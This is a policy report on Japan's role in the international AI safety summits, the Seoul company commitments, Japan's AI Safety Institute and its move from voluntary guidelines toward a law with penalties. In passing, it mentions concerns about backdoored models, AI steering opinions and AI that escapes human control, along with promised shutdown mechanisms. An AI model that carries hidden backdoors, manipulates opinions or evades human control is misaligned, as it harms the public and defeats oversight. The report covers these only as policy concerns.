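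The ministers' meeting was also Japan's best chance at the summit to win new supporters. Nine of the 27 countries that adopted the statement had not joined the Friends Group: Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and Ukraine. At least five of them attended, according to the Japanese ministry's list of main participants. Yet the only bilateral meeting the ministry reported was with Stefan Schnorr, a German state secretary, whose government had helped to write the Code. China also took part in person but did not sign the statement, as the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* shows.

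### The companies' commitments and Kishida's argument

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day. Nine were American, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Two were South Korean (Naver and Samsung Electronics), two were from the United Arab Emirates, and the others were Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists no Japanese company among the sixteen. The UK government had added further organisations by February 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

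The companies promised that before the French summit they would each publish a safety framework for dealing with severe risks. Each would set thresholds beyond which it considered a risk "intolerable", explain how it had chosen them and check how close its models were to them. If a company could not bring a model's risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, keeps a copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

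Kishida's claim about the summits and the Code looks strongest here. The Code leaves developers to decide which risks are "unreasonable". Under the Seoul commitments, the company still decides, but it has to do so in advance and in public. For example, if a company's chatbot gives some help with making a pathogen, the company should test for this and take appropriate action under the Code. Under the commitments, it should already have said how much help would be intolerable, and outsiders could cite that statement if it released the chatbot anyway. The commitments also have a deadline and a list of companies that accepted them, which the G7 did not include in the Code.

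Apart from the frameworks, the companies repeated earlier promises. They committed to eight existing good practices, such as red-teaming and protecting model weights, each of which has a counterpart in the Code. The British government said the commitments built on both the Code and the American voluntary commitments. The Code drew partly on the American commitments, so the White House may deserve as much credit as the Hiroshima process for the overlap. The Code also covers some matters that the companies did not address in Seoul, including copyright and the protection of personal data in training.

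"Complementary" was therefore a reasonable description, at least for severe risks, but it fits disinformation less well. The companies' promise to help users recognise AI-made content is the only part of the four texts that clearly relates to disinformation, and that request was already in the Code.

The summit did not fix the Code's vagueness either. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve developers had published after Seoul and found their commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted all the leading practices its peers then used would still have scored only 54 per cent, three times the median. Allen and Adamson had made much the same complaint about the Code before the summit.

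Japan had little direct say over the thresholds these companies set. The companies agreed to take advice on them from "trusted actors", including, where appropriate, the government of the country where each company has its headquarters. South Korea's government could expect to hear from Naver and Samsung, but none of the original sixteen companies had its headquarters in Japan, so the Japanese government would have to rely mainly on its new institute and its work with the other institutes.

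## What Japan did about the commitments it backed

Kishida left office in October 2024, and most of the follow-up fell to his successors, Shigeru Ishiba and, from October 2025, Sanae Takaichi. The commitments were so loose that Japan could hardly have broken them, so a more informative measure is whether it can now do what they envisaged, such as testing a powerful model or getting a foreign developer to answer questions about one.

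| Undertaking | What had followed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Build public expertise in testing (Bletchley) | Japan AISI opened in February 2024. Two years later it had 31 staff and could not yet evaluate models itself |
| Cooperate on safety science (Seoul) | A network of institutes started in November 2024, and Japan leads its joint testing |
| Help put the Code of Conduct into practice (Seoul) | Companies have been able to report through the OECD since February 2025 |
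| Identify thresholds for severe risks (Seoul) | Governments and companies still had no shared limits |
| Manage frontier AI risks at home (Seoul) | Guidelines in 2024, a law without penalties in 2025, and an outline of an amendment with penalties |

### Japan AISI

In December 2023, a month after Bletchley, Kishida told his AI Strategy Council that Japan would set up an AI safety institute. It opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. This account comes from *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, Cabinet Office slides from early 2026 on strengthening the institute. The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurer Sompo Holdings.

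Because the institute is housed within another agency, IPA, that agency had to adjust its pay rules before the institute could offer specialists high salaries. The Cabinet Office, which leads on AI policy, was also not one of the supervising ministries and was looking into changing the law so that it could become one.

The institute started very small. In early 2026 it had 31 staff, some of whom also had jobs elsewhere, and the Cabinet Office put its funding at ¥380 million from the 2024 supplementary budget. Britain's institute had more than 200 people and had started with £100 million, or about ¥20 billion. The American institute had around 30 people in 2024, but about four times the Japanese institute's funding.

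The Cabinet Office wrote that, because it was short of staff and money, the institute had produced only guides for companies, such as one on what to evaluate in an AI system and another on red-teaming. The institute had not been able to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations. It also had not checked models for hidden backdoors or for attempts to steer people's opinions, which the Cabinet Office considered matters of national security.

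Other organisations did much of the technical work. The National Institute of Informatics, a public research institute, made a data set to improve the safety of Japanese-language models, and Japan AISI gave it to other countries under its own name. The electronics company NEC and others built a tool that automatically checks whether a model produces harmful information. Using outside expertise is reasonable, and foreign institutes would struggle to produce the Japanese-language data. But a government that depends on contractors for its tools may find it hard to judge a new model quickly.

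Limited access to models is another weakness of Japan AISI. On 29 October 2025 it signed a memorandum with Anthropic on sharing evaluation methods, developing tests and exchanging views on where the technology was heading. The Cabinet Office did not list access to unreleased models among the memorandum's main points. The office said that Britain's institute had privileged access to leading models, and that the American one had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release.

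The government has since assigned ¥8.8 billion from the 2025 supplementary budget to strengthening the institute, more than twenty times the earlier figure. The plans include computing power, a dedicated testing facility, evaluation methods for Japanese-language output and safety guidelines for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The institute will also study how to evaluate companies' frontier models in advance.

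In December 2025 Takaichi set a target of 200 staff, to match Britain. The same day, a panel of her Liberal Democratic Party proposed 60 as a first step. The panel also wanted the world's leading developers to commission the institute to evaluate their models before release, a much more demanding role than writing guides. Japan met the Bletchley undertaking promptly by founding an institute, but for two years it did not pay for the expertise the institute needed to be useful as a tester.

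### The network of institutes

In Seoul the leaders had expressed only an "ambition" to develop a network. It started six months later, in November 2024, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States as members. This is nearly the group that signed the Seoul Declaration, except that Kenya was added and Germany and Italy do not have seats separate from the EU's.

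The members have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it. The new name drops the word "safety", as do the new names of two of the leading institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on competitiveness and national security. Japan's institute kept its name, although Takaichi's instruction to expand it was also about AI security.

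Japan leads the network's work on joint testing, which fits Kishida's offer in Seoul to work on comparable safety tests. The institute leading it cannot evaluate models itself, but much of the job is probably getting members to agree on methods and organising the exercises, and Japan's research institutes can supply technical help. This is the only Seoul undertaking in which a modest promise led to a definite result.

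### Company reporting under the Code

The G7's digital ministers agreed in March 2024 to develop a way of monitoring whether companies follow the Code of Conduct, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. After a trial that year, the OECD began running a scheme in February 2025 in which organisations that develop AI report on how they are carrying out the Code.

The scheme fills the most obvious gap in the Code and is close to what Allen and Adamson had recommended for CSIS in early 2024. Its value depends on how much companies disclose. If a developer reports that it hired outside experts to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, a customer can compare that with other developers' reports and question a company that leaves the subject out. But a short statement that the tests took place would not show whether they were any good. The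 safety frameworks that companies published after Seoul were similarly vague.

The Japanese government still saw a need to increase participation. The ministry reported that its two priorities for the Hiroshima AI Process under Canada's G7 chairmanship in 2025 were getting companies to use the reporting scheme and adding members to the Friends Group.

The second has gone well. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs told a United Nations meeting that membership had reached about 70 countries and regions by July 2026.

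There is also a Partners' Community for companies and other organisations, which had 26 members in October 2025, according to the *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Ten had just joined, including Anthropic, the software company Adobe, the United Nations Development Programme and the World Economic Forum. The last two are not frontier developers. Membership is a sign of support, so 26 is not the number of companies reporting on their conduct.

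### From guidelines to penalties

Japan's domestic rules began as advice, in the AI Guidelines for Business that the government published in April 2024. A month later, Kishida told the leaders in Seoul that the guidelines reflected the results of the Hiroshima AI Process. Japan AISI helped with the guidelines and compared them with their American counterpart. The comparison could save companies some duplicated work.

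Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. The Cabinet Office said the law was needed because Japan was behind in developing and using AI and many people were worried about the risks. The law provides for official guidelines in line with the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's set of voluntary texts on AI.

This did not make the commitments binding on companies. The government may investigate, guide and advise, but do no more, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). If a company released a model that helped people break into hospital computers, officials could investigate and recommend a fix, but they could not use the law to order one.

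New models strained this approach within a year. In June 2026 the government issued a draft revision of its AI Basic Plan, which sets out policy under the law, about six months after adopting the first version. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* attributed the haste to rapid technical progress. Officials were concerned about cyberattacks using advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The draft also included support for technology to detect AI-made content, so disinformation, Kishida's usual example, remained a concern.

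On 10 July, in remarks published by the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, Takaichi announced a review of the AI law and related rules so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI. She also promised to strengthen Japan AISI again. In October the chief cabinet secretary told the minister responsible to continue with both, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

A government working group then moved quickly. On 11 November it discussed a draft under which companies whose AI exceeded a certain level of performance would have to take safety measures. A week later it had an outline, which 日本時事新聞 reported in more detail:

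- The duties would apply to providers of high-performance AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks, or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.
- Providers would have to take safety measures and report to the government.
- Penalties would apply only to companies that failed to report or disobeyed an order.
- Foreign companies would have the same duties.

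Kyodo News reported that by 29 November the government had settled the outline of an amendment. It would require reports of serious incidents, and one of its aims was to deal with AI that escapes human control. The amendment still needs parliament's approval, and much depends on the level of performance the government sets.

The government could penalise a company for poor safeguards only if it had first ordered the company to improve and the company had refused. Even so, this would be a real change from 2023, when Japan depended on other governments to share their test results. Under the amendment, Japan could demand a report directly from an American company and penalise it for not replying. Officials' ability to judge the report would depend on Japan AISI.

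### Paris, New Delhi and the Paris Call

Japan remained a keen supporter of the later summits but sent no one very senior. The Paris summit in February 2025 allowed only in-person attendance, so Ishiba could not take part from Tokyo as Kishida had. A parliamentary vice-minister for foreign affairs went instead. The Cabinet Office compared the in-person representatives of ten governments and the EU at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, and found that only Japan had never sent anyone of ministerial rank or higher.

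In Paris, Japan backed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that Britain and the United States declined to support. On 11 February, it also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Council of Europe (2025) called the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. A country must ratify the treaty before the obligations apply to it, but the signature shows that the Japanese government did not object to every binding text on AI.

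Takaichi sent a video message to the New Delhi summit in February 2026, as Kishida had for Seoul. The text from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs closely resembles Kishida's message. Takaichi praised the Hiroshima AI Process, gave the latest membership of the Friends Group and named information security as a risk. Unlike Kishida, she also asked other countries to support bringing an AI summit to Japan.

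Takaichi had first told ministries to work on hosting an AI summit in December 2025, as Jiji Press reported in *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan* (2025). Switzerland will host in 2027, so the Cabinet Office was aiming for 2028 or later. It expected a summit to raise Japan's standing, spread the Hiroshima AI Process and attract foreign investment. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, endorsed the idea in April 2026, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

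Macron then held a meeting on AI security on 9 November, which Takaichi joined online. She warned that cutting-edge AI posed new security problems, including cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). Kishida had not mentioned loss of control in his message to Seoul. Takaichi also repeated her hope of hosting a summit early.

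The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its supporters credited the Hiroshima process and the companies' Seoul commitments with laying the groundwork for cooperation. They committed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promised to have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training.

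Japan signed the Paris declaration on AI safety and security, probably just too late for the first list of signatories. That list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, has six governments and omits Japan, but Canada noted that it was still open and being updated. The next day's list, in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has nine governments, including Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, still reported on 11 November that Takaichi had not signed.

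The lists also differ on Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that the Canadian list includes among the companies and the Dutch list omits. If the Canadian list is right, a Japanese developer has now joined an international safety commitment of this kind, which none did in Seoul.

### Are voluntary rules enough?

The Cabinet Office placed Japan's approach between America's preference for little regulation and the EU's binding law. There is a decent case for this middle course. Japan had few frontier developers in 2023, so a strict law would have fallen mainly on foreign companies whose products and investment it wanted. The government could also revise its Basic Plan within months when new models appeared, more easily than it could have changed detailed legislation. A shared law would probably not have attracted the 70 or so members of the Friends Group.

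Critics reply that such texts have no force when a company or government does not want to comply. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacked enforcement power. Stanciuc notes that it set no shared limits on risk. The ministers in Seoul had hoped for proposals on thresholds by early 2025, so progress on this point has been poor. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call.

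The critics' best evidence is now the Japanese government's decision in November 2026 that it needed orders and penalties for the most capable systems, after arguing for guidelines since 2023. It evidently did not think the Code was enough on its own. The earlier work still has some value, because the Code had asked developers three years before to test for cyber and weapons risks, and companies that did so should find the new duties easier to meet. Habuka and Socol de la Osa thought some companies might follow the Code because they expected a law later, and any that did were right about Japan.

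### What the summits changed

Japan AISI is the clearest result of the summits. The Cabinet Office traced the institute to Bletchley and to Kishida's instruction a month later. Japan might have followed Britain and the United States anyway, but both set up their institutes around the time of the summit, so its influence is hard to separate from theirs. The Seoul summit also did much to bring about the network of AI safety institutes, because governments first jointly stated that aim there.

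Japan would probably have done the rest without the summits. It had started the Hiroshima AI Process six months before Bletchley, and the G7 ministers agreed to monitor the Code two months before Seoul. In a March 2026 message to the Friends Group, published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, Takaichi recalled that she had already proposed discussing international AI principles at a G7 meeting in 2016, when she was communications minister. The guidelines for business and the 2025 law continued that work.

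The harder line of 2026 had more to do with events. The Cabinet Office argued for a stronger Japan AISI by citing Anthropic's report that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to carry out cyberattacks with little human involvement. Claude Mythos then added to the worry. Takaichi's government also had economic and strategic motives. According to Jiji Press' *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026), it plans to declare that Japan aims to be the leading AI nation after the United States and China, and it wants to rely less on other countries' AI.

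The summits still helped Japan respond. When Takaichi wanted the government to evaluate powerful models, it already had an institute to expand and foreign counterparts to learn from.
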